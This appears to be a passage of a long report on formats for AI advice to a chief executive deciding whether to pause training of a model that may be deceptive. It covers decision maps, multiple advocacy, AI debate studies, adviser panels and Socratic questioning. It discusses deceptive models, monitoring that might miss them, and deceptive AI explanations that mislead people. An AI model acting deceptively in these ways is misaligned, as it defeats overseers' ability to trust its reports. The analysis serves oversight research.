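A crux is most useful when it is a question that someone can investigate. A safety team can do more with "Is there more than a 10% chance that the false reports are deliberate?" than with "How dangerous is this model?", especially if the AI adds which test would change the answer and how long that test would take.

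One test for a value premise is whether two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about it. The clearest way to state such a premise is as a trade. Few people have an opinion on whether L is 20 times C, but a chief executive can think about the question "Would you accept 20 pauses like this one to prevent one such failure?" Somebody who would accept at most eight has put L at 80.

The resulting map can be short:

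> Pausing is better if there is more than a 10% chance that the model is deceptive. This assumes that a deceptive model would do 20 times as much harm as the pause costs, and that 90 days would let you avert half of it. If you think the harm would be only eight times the cost, the threshold rises to 25%. I estimate the chance at about 15%, so the choice depends on how bad you think the harm would be. If you have no plan for using the 90 days, a pause may not be worth it.

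### Advisers who leave the choice open

Scientists who advise governments have long argued about the same division of work. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an online series based on his book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for experts. The "pure scientist" prefers to stay out of policy. The "science arbiter" answers factual questions. The "issue advocate" tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. The "honest broker" clarifies or widens the range of options. *Devaluing Science*, an article in The New Atlantis, quotes the book's definition of this last role, in which decision-makers then narrow the options by their own "preferences and values". Pielke's example of an honest broker is a travel website such as Expedia, which shows people where they could go without telling them where they should go.

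Pielke (2007) considers open advocacy essential to democracy but objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who promotes a preference while claiming only to report the science. He warns in the book's closing chapter that advocacy by scientists often takes this form. By that standard, an AI that says "I would pause" is a more respectable adviser than one that prefers a pause and slants its map of the options to favor one without saying so. Whether anyone can choose the options neutrally is a separate dispute.

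The right role also depends on the decision. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a national abortion policy. When a tornado is coming, everybody wants to survive, so people mainly need to know where it is heading. People who agree on all the medical facts about abortion can still disagree about the law. The pause question resembles both cases, since nobody wants a deceptive model but people differ on what they would give up to avoid one. Pielke also doubts that any individual can be an honest broker on a highly political issue, because everyone has biases and gaps in knowledge, and he prefers committees. A single AI model also has biases and gaps, so in this respect it is probably more like an individual than a committee.

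A rival view is that analysts should stop claiming to be neutral. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), takes up the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan", an analyst who accepts that all analysis serves some interests and values more than others but still tries to help people solve a problem together without narrowing their choices. An AI that followed Lindblom would map much the same options, cruxes and values, but would first disclose whose priorities had shaped the map.

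Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) also go further than Pielke, arguing in *Cartography of pathways* that people often have to revise their goals once they see what pursuing them involves. A travel website, by contrast, is designed for travellers who already know what they want. Edenhofer is an economist who co-chaired the part of the UN's climate panel that deals with cutting emissions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a government aims to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and its taxes and subsidies lead to a large increase in bioenergy. Growing the crops takes land, which raises emissions again and may threaten food supplies. The government then has to add food security to its goals, and may even reconsider the 2°C target.

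The chief executive's goals could change in the same way. Suppose the company wants to stay ahead because it believes it is more careful than its rivals. If the map shows that staying ahead means building on a model the company's own safety team cannot understand, the company would have to give up some of the care that made its lead worth having. An AI that treated "stay ahead" as a fixed value and looked only for the best way to achieve it would miss this conflict.

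Edenhofer and Kowarsch want researchers to be the "mapmakers" and politicians the "navigators". Researchers should work with the people affected to map several policy options, including their side effects and the value judgments behind them. They think this would also make politicians more accountable, because politicians shown several workable options can no longer claim that science left them only one. A chief executive could make the same excuse after receiving a single verdict from an AI, but would find it harder to do so if the AI had set out several options.

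According to Edenhofer and Kowarsch, the climate panel already follows this model to some extent. Its 2014 report on cutting emissions explored what different levels of ambition would involve without recommending one. Such restraint does not guarantee that people will see the panel as neutral. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Pielke had earlier accused the panel of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis.

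Governments have asked for a similar kind of advice on AI. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report is meant to inform policy but, according to its introductory pages, "does not make specific policy recommendations". It sets out the evidence on each risk, the gaps in that evidence and the main challenges for policymakers, and includes four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The lack of recommendations may reflect diplomacy as well as principle, since the countries involved include China, India and the United Kingdom, which would struggle to agree on a list.

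Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma has the same structure as the pause question. Their report gives no thresholds, though, so a minister learns what is uncertain but not how much evidence would be enough to act. They also write in a summary heading that "layering multiple approaches" makes risk management more robust, which a minister could reasonably take as a recommendation.

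### What clinicians asked to see

People may want something different from what theorists of advice think they need. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed the developers of a medical AI system at a Norwegian hospital for 18 months (*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, 2026). The system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants and saw its estimate only after deciding on further treatment.

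The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need in order to trust the system, and got no useful answers. They then showed the clinicians the estimate alone. The estimate for the first infant was 1%. The clinicians agreed with it, and nobody was very interested. The estimate for the second infant was also 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about that child. One of them, whom the study calls Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

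The developers had expected questions about how the model worked. Instead they built a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could rewatch the suspicious parts. Using the graph, Hanne and a colleague found a clenched fist near the end of the third infant's video, which they judged harmless without other signs. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," Hanne said. For the eighth infant, the model estimated the risk at 76%, though the clinicians considered it low. Hanne rewatched the video and assessed the child again. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the disorder, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

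This supports one part of the case for mapping. The clinicians wanted to test particular pieces of evidence against their own judgment, much as in Miller's third step. A safety team might want a link from each alarming figure to the sessions behind it. But the system still gave a risk estimate, which is a verdict, and the clinicians did not ask the developers to remove it. The study is also very small, two of its authors were among the people it studied, and one of them may profit if the system reaches the market.

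Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding". When clinicians found a clenched fist where the graph peaked, they could easily assume that the fist had caused the peak, although nothing in the graph showed that. A chief executive who finds the AI's cruxes familiar could likewise conclude too quickly that the AI thinks as they do. Hanne's first thought about the eighth infant was "what did I miss?", which suggests that experts who disagree with a model can doubt their own judgment before they doubt the model's.

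### Effort, clutter and inexperience

Mapping takes work. The Norwegian clinicians spent extra time rewatching videos, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch call their kind of mapping "an immense and time-consuming effort". An AI can draw a map in minutes, but somebody still has to read and consider it while the training run continues. Miller accepts this and recommends evaluative AI only for rare, fairly important decisions, and for people who have time to explore the options. The pause question qualifies as rare and important, but most of a chief executive's daily decisions don't. Much of the remaining effort goes into deciding how much harm is worth how much delay, a judgment that a company should be reluctant to hand over.

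A map can also obscure the most important point. Two yes-or-no questions produce four cases, which a reader can keep in mind, but ten produce 1,024. Testing which inputs change the answer helps, because it gives the AI grounds for omitting the rest, and an auditor can repeat the test. But the test cannot reveal an option or consideration that the AI never included. Epoch's models struggled to pick out key findings, and a model with that weakness could produce a well-organized map of the wrong question. Miller's first step carries the same risk, because a doctor may never examine a diagnosis that the system has filtered out.

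The most serious objection is that some people lack the expertise to judge the evidence. Hanne could dismiss a clenched fist because she had specialised in cerebral palsy, but a newly appointed minister has no comparable basis for judging whether a likelihood ratio should be 3 or 30. Sporsem and colleagues leave open what novices would need. Le and colleagues found some benefits for lay people, but their task was about house prices, and most adults know roughly what makes a house expensive.

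One reply is to treat facts and values differently. The AI can give the minister a firm estimate of the chance of deception, with a range and the main reason for it, since she could do little with the raw evidence. But she is no novice at judging how much delay the country should accept to avoid a disaster, and no technical expert has a better claim to decide. She still has to take the estimate on trust, and she may misread it. If she is in a hurry, she could think a 15% chance of deception is low and continue, even if her own values put the threshold for pausing at 10%. The AI can prevent that mistake by adding which option each set of values favours: "If you would accept 20 pauses to prevent one such failure, pause. If you would accept only eight, continue." The map then contains two verdicts, and the minister only has to decide which one applies to her.

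## The case for rival advocates

A decision map leaves out whatever its author overlooked. Rival advocates have a motive to find those omissions, because an adviser who has to win the argument for continuing will search hard for weak points in the case for pausing. Courts rely on this motive, and political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether governments should too.

### Organised disagreement

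Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, thought that presidents could benefit from disagreements among their advisers. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972), he proposed *multiple advocacy*, a procedure in which advisers argue for rival options before the decision-maker under a neutral manager, the *custodian*. Together, the decision-maker and the custodian must find an advocate for every option worth considering, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affect the choice.

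George counted staff and money as resources, along with access to the president, the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. At an AI company, the head of product may see the chief executive every day while the head of safety gets an hour a month. A debate between them would be unequal even if both had the same time to speak. Advocates also need time to prepare and to answer each other. George noted that balanced debate is harder to arrange during an international crisis, when it matters most.

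The standard illustration compares President Eisenhower's 1954 decision against sending ground troops to Vietnam with President Johnson's escalation of the war in 1965. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, recounts that Eisenhower liked to gather officials with different responsibilities and "listen to them debate". Johnson, according to a memorandum by his CIA director, John McCone, wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering". The comparison is suggestive, but the two presidents also faced different wars. George himself conceded that the officials who argued so vigorously in 1954 mostly lacked adequate analysis to support their arguments.

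### Nine malfunctions and four forbidden jobs

George studied American decisions about whether to intervene or escalate abroad, and identified nine ways the decision process can go wrong. He judged the process by how far it fell short of rational decision-making, regardless of the outcome, because unforeseeable events also affect outcomes. His list therefore suits decisions like the pause question.

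| Malfunction | How it might look in the pause question |
|---|---|
| The leader and advisers agree too quickly on the problem and the response | Everybody treats the odd behaviour as a bug to fix before launch |
| Advisers disagree, but over too narrow a range | They argue about 60 days or 90 and never about approaching the rivals |
| An unpopular option has no advocate | Nobody will defend an indefinite pause in front of investors |
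| Advisers settle their differences in private and present a united front | The heads of safety and product agree on "extra monitoring" the night before |
| Advisers agree among themselves that the leader must face a hard decision, but nobody raises it | Several managers distrust the model, and each waits for another to speak |
| The leader depends on a single channel of information | One team designs the tests, runs them and reports the results |
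| Only a plan's supporters have examined its assumptions | The team that wants to continue is alone in judging that monitoring would catch deception |
| The leader hears a doubt but asks nobody qualified to look into it | An engineer questions the monitoring, and the chief executive thanks her and moves on |
| A consensus impresses the leader, who never asks how firm it is | Five managers favour continuing, but three of them are following the chief scientist |

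A custodian who spots one of these can strengthen the weaker side, recruit an advocate for a neglected option, open a second channel of information or have outsiders examine a plan's assumptions. An AI could help most when an option has no advocate. George cites an account of President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted them, yet neither the secretary of defence nor the secretary of state would take the political risk of recommending a change. The issue reached Nixon only because the White House had its own system for ordering studies. A chatbot can argue for an unpopular option without risking a career. But it can't report what several managers privately believe if none of them tells it. And if the chief executive asks one chatbot about everything, that chatbot becomes the single channel of information.

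George wanted the president's national security adviser to be the custodian and to give up four other jobs: advising on policy, defending it in public, looking after the president's personal power, and carrying out decisions. A custodian who has recommended a policy or defended it on television has a reason to give its opponents a poor hearing.

McGeorge Bundy, who served Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, shows the difficulty. I. M. Destler's review *The President's Man* describes him as an honest broker most of the time, with Vietnam as the big exception. In late 1964 and early 1965, he joined the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in pressing a reluctant Johnson to escalate. Bundy was the official best placed to make sure that Johnson heard the opposing case, and this was the decision where his neutrality mattered most.

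Later practice has not followed George closely. In *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, written for incoming White House teams, Burke (2024) still recommends an honest broker who cares about representing different views fairly, and considers involvement in carrying out policy the riskiest addition to the job. Henry Kissinger was both national security advisor and secretary of state from 1973 to 1975. Marco Rubio has held both posts more recently, and a 2026 opinion article published by AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, blames several missteps early that year on the lack of a rigorous process for coordinating departments.

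### Destler's objections and Carter's White House

In *Comment*, a reply published with George's article, Destler (1972) objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid little attention to how the custodian would get the leverage to perform it. Cabinet secretaries may ignore a custodian who has no policy of his own. Robert Cutler, who ran Eisenhower's system and came closest to George's ideal, seemed to Destler to have had far less influence than the role would require.

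Destler also worried about problems outside the debate itself. Officials may not carry out a decision faithfully, and he quotes Kissinger, who spent "considerable time" making sure that they followed presidential orders. He also quotes Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen, who said that a president choosing between pieces of advice is "also choosing between conflicting advisers". A president may hesitate to overrule a cabinet secretary who has argued for a policy in front of colleagues, however good the opposing case was.

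George's rejoinder ran in the same issue of the American Political Science Review (1972). In his original article, he had already admitted that his evidence came from one special class of foreign policy decisions, and that a broader base would help to show where the method works. He had also suggested that a competent analytical staff reporting directly to the executive could restrain partisan analysis. Such a staff gives the custodian some leverage, because advocates take more care with their facts when somebody will check them. But it does little about officials who lose the argument and then stall on carrying out the decision.

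Alexander Moens tested the theory on the Carter administration. In his thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* (Moens, 1988), he judged that the administration's first two years came close to George's design, and examined its decisions on proposals for deep cuts in nuclear arms, the war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of full relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. The custodian was Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. The publisher's summary of *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (Moens, 1990), a book on the same four cases, describes how Brzezinski changed from broker to advocate.

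Moens found that when Carter's advisers broadly agreed, the system produced no real range of options. He concluded that a custodian could improve matters in such cases by joining the debate, despite George's ban on advocacy. He also thought that George's bans on diplomacy and public speaking were too strict. In his view, the system broke down because the custodian disregarded the free flow of information and open participation among the advisers. So a custodian may sometimes argue, provided that everyone else's arguments still reach the president.

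*The Thinker, the Doer and the Decider*, a later thesis on the same administration, puts more of the blame on Carter. It argues that his insistence on a range of advice set off the struggle between Brzezinski and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and that he could not manage that struggle or form a clear strategy. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* (2016) calls this danger "polythink", in which opinions vary so widely that the group is paralysed.

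*Foreign-Policy Advising* (Haney, 2005) reports that a 1987 study by Herek, Janis and Huth compared a range of American crises and found that decisions with more defects in the process were more likely to fail. This is about the best evidence on decisions of this size, though historians may look harder for defects when they know that a policy failed. The finding also covers many kinds of defect, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having advocates.

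### Dissent to order

Experimenters have isolated that effect in much smaller decisions. They usually compare two methods. In devil's advocacy, somebody criticises a plan without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, one side builds a full counterplan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate.

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan gave small groups of business students a strategy case to solve. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. When Charles Schwenk pooled the results of experiments on these methods in 1990, devil's advocacy did better than a single expert's plan, while dialectical inquiry had no reliable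 advantage over either.

The participants were students judging business cases, and expert raters decided which answers were good. George had raised another problem with such laboratory experiments. In one, 58 simulated budget committees decided by majority or unanimity, whereas in government a leader usually hears the arguments and then decides alone.

Whether the dissenter is sincere also matters. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member truly disagreed with groups in which one member had been told to play devil's advocate. Authentic dissent led people to think of more solutions and more original ones, while role-played dissent tended to make them think of further reasons for what they already believed. A 2013 Brookings paper on federal decision-making treats minority voices as the basic remedy for conformity, and Nemeth's research suggests that these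 voices help even when they are wrong.

Politicians can also make a dissenter harmless. George cites the "domestication" of devil's advocates under Johnson. George Ball argued against escalation in Vietnam, and the White House could point to him as proof that it had heard the other side. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey also opposed the bombing of North Vietnam, and by one account the inner circle shut him out for months.

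An AI told to argue for pausing is playing devil's advocate. The chief executive knows it would have argued for continuing if asked, and so learns nothing from the side it takes. But when the head of safety risks her job to say "stop", her willingness to take that risk is itself evidence for pausing.

### When human judges hear AI debaters

AI has one clear advantage over George's cabinet secretaries, because a single model can write the best case for each side with the same skill, files and number of words. This removes much of the inequality that George wanted a custodian to correct, since a weaker department's case no longer depends on having an eloquent head.

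The latest experiment with human judges offers some support for debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigned each debater one of two opposing statements to defend over three rounds before a single judge. The instructions named winning as the main objective, allowed "persuasive rhetoric" as well as logic, and forbade the debaters to concede. Human judges could still correct themselves under these conditions, but weaker AI models did not. A company whose busy leaders had a cheaper model read the arguments and report the winner could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

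*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment on topics about which people already held strong views. Judges first recorded whether they thought a claim was true and how confident they were. Some then questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides, and others questioned a single AI consultant. The AIs had reference sources and had to cite them. On claims about Covid-19, debate raised accuracy by roughly 10% more than the consultant did. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained more from debate than sceptics did.

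The idea dates from 2018, when Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. The first results, from Alicia Parrish and her colleagues in 2022, showed that short written debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer exchanges did better. In 2023 Julian Michael and his colleagues had people debate stories that the judges couldn't read, and the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single consultant. A year later Akbir Khan and his colleagues used AI debaters on similar questions, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

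In these hidden-story studies, the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time. An adviser that was right eight times out of ten would be much harder for debate to beat, and that is the kind of adviser leaders would be comparing with debate when choosing a format.

All these judges faced factual questions with known answers. None had to decide how much delay a small risk of catastrophe is worth.

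### Does the better talker win?

Khan and his colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters would mislead the judges. When they selected for persuasiveness, the judges became more accurate. Persuasion seems to have helped the truthful side more, perhaps because that side had better material. The debaters could quote from the hidden story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

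The pause question has a factual part that resembles this. One advocate says the false reports come from a logging bug, the other points to a session in which the bug was absent, and the chief executive can follow a link to the log. As long as the judge can check the evidence, an advocate for the wrong answer cannot overcome it through skill.

The value premise can't be checked against a log. If one advocate describes a deceptive model spreading through hospitals and power stations, and the other describes a careless rival taking and keeping the lead, both stories may be fair. The chief executive may still judge a catastrophe to be as bad as eight pauses or as bad as twenty, depending on which story was more vivid, and checking quotations would not reveal that influence. The experiments on debate therefore give much stronger support for letting advocates argue over the chance of deception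 than for letting them argue over what matters. A leader could reduce the risk by writing down how many pauses a catastrophe is worth before reading either case, and then explaining any change.

A persuasive explanation can also lead readers to accept a single verdict, but they know they have heard only one side, whereas after a debate they may feel that they have heard everything.

### A panel of AI advisers

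A simpler substitute for debate is to ask several AIs the same question and compare their answers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran online experiments with 348 people in Japan, 260 of whom took part in the study of panel size. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether somebody would want a second date. They gave a first answer, saw advice and reasons from one, three or five AIs, then answered again. Each AI was right in 70% of cases, while the participants' first answers were right in 64%.

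With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task, but the number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers brought no further gain on any task.

Agreement among the AIs affected people more than the number of AIs did. The table covers panels of three AIs, in cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

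| Task | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: AIs unanimous | Same: one AI dissents | Switched to a correct majority: AIs unanimous | Same: one AI dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

With one dissenter, people were far more likely to keep a correct answer, but also more likely to keep a wrong one. Dissent reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Across all these disagreements, people were no more accurate when the AIs were split, and on the income task they were slightly less accurate. "The majority seemed more correct, so I followed it," one participant wrote about the reoffending task. Others reported feeling pressure to go along. Solomon Asch had found the same pressure in groups of people decades earlier, when participants gave an obviously wrong answer in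 37% of trials because everyone around them had given it.

When five AIs split four to one, people's answers still improved. When they split three to two, there was no significant improvement on any task. This should worry supporters of multiple advocacy, which aims to create an even split. But Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers each gave one prediction and did not respond to one another, and participants, unlike the judges of the Covid claims, could not question them. An even split may be useful only when people can find out what the disagreement is about, rather than just count votes.

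The value of agreement among advisers depends on whether they err independently. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three will be right in 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is correct about 93% of the time. If the three are really one model under different names, they always agree and are correct only 70% of the time, but the chief executive sees the same three matching answers in both situations.

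Models from different developers fall in between, since they learn from much of the same text. Debate has the same problem, because if both advocates overlook an option, the result is George's second malfunction. A lively argument makes the omission harder to notice.

### The pause question with advocates

At the AI company, the chief executive could appoint three advocates. The head of product would argue for continuing under close monitoring, the head of safety for a 90-day pause, and the head of policy for an offer to pause if both rival companies do. All three already hold something like these views, so their dissent is authentic. Each would use an AI, preferably from a different developer, to find evidence and strengthen their argument, and all would have the same access to the test results.

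The custodian should be someone whose position does not depend on the training run, such as an independent director. The chief executive, who is already convinced that the company is more careful than its rivals, is a poor choice, and so is anyone who will have to defend the decision in public.

After the first round, the custodian might send the chief executive a note:

> Every case assumes that your rivals are not pausing, which nobody has confirmed. The case for continuing assumes that our monitoring would catch a deceptive model, but only the team that built the monitoring has tested it. I have asked an outside group to repeat the test by Thursday. Nobody has argued for pausing only the largest run, so I have found someone who will. Three of the five managers who support continuing told me separately that they are unsure.

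Almost every sentence corresponds to a malfunction on George's list, and none requires the custodian to have a view on pausing. The custodian can also check whether eloquence is swaying the chief executive's deputies by having the AIs swap sides and write the briefs again. If the deputies prefer the same model's brief both times, they are responding to the writing.

The procedure would take several days of senior people's time. The company could stop the run until the debate ends, so that a long debate does not mean continuing by default. If stopping is too expensive, that would give the chief executive some information about the cost of a pause.

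### An AI as custodian

Much of a custodian's work suits an AI, which has no department to protect. It can read every brief, list unsourced claims, notice when two advocates share an assumption, and ask everyone the same awkward question.

George's four forbidden jobs are a bigger obstacle than they first appear, because a company's chatbot may already do all of them. It may advise the chief executive on policy in other conversations and draft the statement that will defend the decision. Its developers may have trained it to please the person it is talking to, which is close to guarding that person's interests. AI agents may also be carrying out the training run under discussion. A separate model with access only to the debate would avoid some of these conflicts, but it would introduce a new conflict if one of the two rivals made it.

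Destler's question about leverage is even harder to answer. An AI can report that the head of product has withheld a test result, but it cannot confront him in person, and the chief executive can close the chat window. Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, said that colleagues must see the holder of that job as "an honest representative of their viewpoint", as USC Dornsife quotes him, or the system breaks down. A head of safety has little reason to see an AI that way if they suspect that the chief executive chose the model, wrote its instructions and can rerun it until it produces a summary the chief executive likes. Companies would probably do better to give the role to a person with the authority to delay the decision, and let that person use an AI to check the briefs.

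## The case for asking questions instead of answering

Custodians work mainly by asking awkward questions. An AI could put such questions directly to the chief executive and offer no advice. Supporters of this format think that people who have to work out their own answers build a mental model of the problem, which they can use later without the AI.

To answer "what would make you stop?", the chief executive has to work out what a pause is for, which risks matter and which facts the choice depends on. If circumstances change, the chief executive can revisit that reasoning and revise one part of it. Someone who reads the same reasoning in an AI's explanation may agree with every step and still be unable to reproduce it.

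Research on learning gives some support for asking questions instead of answering them. In a 1994 study, Michelene Chi and her colleagues asked schoolchildren to explain each line of a passage about the circulatory system as they read it. These children understood the system better afterwards than children who had read the passage twice. The finding may not carry over to a chief executive wondering whether a model is deceptive, because the executive, unlike the children, does not have the facts at hand.

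Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, argue that an explanation leads people to reason backwards from the machine's answer to the data behind it, while a question leads them to reason forwards to a decision and can expose assumptions they had not noticed making. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) likewise hopes to turn "our robot secretaries into Socratic gadflies", after Socrates, who questioned Athenians until they found they could not defend their beliefs.

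### Three questions about the pause

Suppose the AI replies to the chief executive's message by asking, "If you keep your lead, what will you use it for?" The chief executive says that the company will do safety research its rivals would neglect. The AI asks how much of the past year's computing power went to such research. The chief executive doesn't know, which reveals that the case for continuing depends on an assumption nobody has checked.

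The AI then asks for a threshold: "How likely would deception have to be for you to stop, even if neither rival did?" After some thought, the chief executive says one in four. A decision map could have produced the same threshold, but the chief executive reached it without a formula. The AI then asks for the safety team's own estimate, but nobody has asked the team for one.

Finally, the AI asks, "What could the team show you by Friday that would change your mind?" The chief executive decides that training should stop if the false reports continue after the team fixes a known logging bug. The chief executive has now requested an estimate and set a test with a deadline, although the AI has supplied no facts or recommendation.

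The threshold is the least reliable part. People often invent such numbers on the spot, and their estimates tend to stay close to any figure they have just heard, so asking "would you stop at 5%?" might have led to a much lower answer. The AI can check by working up from 1%, asking whether the chief executive would stop there, and down from 60%, asking whether they would carry on. If the two approaches lead to very different numbers, the chief executive doesn't have a threshold yet.

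### Explanations turned into questions

The best-known experiment on this format is *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), in which 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. The study compared no feedback, explanations from an AI that was always correct, and questions that the AI made from the information behind its judgment. People spotted significantly more of the flawed statements with the questions than with the explanations or no feedback.

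One statement claimed that violent video games cause aggression, citing a player who stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. The corresponding question was whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays will be aggressive. Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!* reports that half the participants accepted the statement's logic, but 70% spotted the fallacy when they saw the question. These figures are second-hand and cover a single item. The project's own page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that questions made people want more information before they made up their minds.

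The AI that explained itself in this experiment was never wrong, so anyone who always deferred to it would have had a perfect score. The explanations did worse than the questions because people rejected some that were right. This is under-reliance, though designers often cite the experiment as evidence that questions remedy over-reliance. The AI had also already found the fallacy, and its question pointed straight at it, so the experiment supports well-aimed hints from an adviser who knows the answer, not open questions. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends the method but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their actual users.

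Later studies give better reasons to be wary of explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people that the AI's answer was correct, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 589 people, found that deceptive AI explanations increased belief in false headlines more than AI labels that called the headlines true without explaining why. An AI that asks an open question at least doesn't give people a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

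But people can also learn from AI that gives them answers. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 628 people that compared two kinds of explanation. One only justified the AI's choice, while the other contrasted it with the choice a person would probably have made. People who received the contrastive explanations were better at deciding on their own afterward.

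### A question without the fact

A newer experiment gives much less support for asking questions. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false. Participants answered once, could then request advice, and answered again. The advice came in eight styles, with five claims for each. Average accuracy rose from 56% to 72%, but results varied a great deal between styles.

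One claim was that Phil Knight created the company ASICS. A direct answer gives the decisive fact, that Knight co-founded Nike. A Socratic response is a question, such as "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" The third style in the table below, a scaffold, leads the reader through the reasoning in steps. For a claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, the scaffold began with the point that the wall only had to withstand weapons such as swords and spears, so its builders did not need concrete. It then described the stone and packed earth they used.

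| | Direct answer | Step-by-step scaffold | Socratic question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | significant gain | significant gain, about 22 points | no significant gain |
| Participants revised their answer | 79.8% | 77.0% | 62.8% |
| Extra time compared with a direct answer | – | 11.7 seconds | 18.3 seconds |
| Preference among the eight styles | middle | middle | middle |

Sabouri and colleagues contradict themselves on whether scaffolds or direct answers produced the largest gain, but their result for questions is clearer. Questions prompted the fewest revisions of any style of advice, and revisions towards the truth barely outnumbered revisions away from it. Confidence still rose after every style, including questions. A chief executive could likewise leave a conversation full of probing questions more confident but no closer to the right decision.

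The questions may have failed because they left out the relevant fact. In the ASICS example, somebody who knows that Knight co-founded Nike can use the question, but somebody who doesn't learns only that Nike has something to do with the answer. Another style of advice included the facts but added deliberate absurdities. It described the noble gases as "generous gases maintaining high-class stature" while also mentioning that they have no smell and rarely react. This style raised accuracy by about 18 points, more than the questions did.

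The comparison strongly favours direct answers, because Sabouri and colleagues built them from Wikipedia passages that the writers of the claims had marked as decisive. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when a verdict is wrong. The researchers accept that such a reliable source is rarely available where checking matters most, and no passage settles the pause question. Each style also had its own five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, advice that merely made people suspicious could raise their scores. Participants also got a single question with no follow-up, whereas the questions about the pause each built on the previous answer.

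The objection that questions cannot supply missing facts still holds when the person has no way of finding the answer. A chief executive cannot learn whether interpretability tools can detect deception just by being asked about it. The objection is much weaker when the person already knows the answer, such as how much delay the company would accept to avoid a disaster, or which board member would resign over a pause. If the chief executive lacks a fact that a colleague could find within days, a question may be as useful as an answer, provided someone asks the colleague.

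### A climate decision in the classroom

A school experiment is closer to the pause question because its problem had no right answer. Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, asked 270 secondary-school students how a community should respond to worsening climate impacts, given the costs, fairness and duties to future generations. One group of 90 investigated the problem with an AI that asked Socratic questions, demanded evidence and raised the views of people the student had overlooked, but would not make the decision. Another 90 did the same investigation with printed guiding questions and a teacher's help. The last 90 had ordinary lessons on the same material.

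Each student completed worksheets before and after, covering seven steps from defining the problem to monitoring the results. Total scores, which could range from 7 to 28, rose by 5.99 points in the AI group, 4.63 with printed questions and 2.59 in ordinary lessons. The AI's advantage over printed questions was largest in monitoring and in planning how to carry out a decision, where students had started weakest. Printed questions can't adapt to a student's answers, so a student who answers "How will you know if it worked?" with "we will check" isn't prompted to be more specific.

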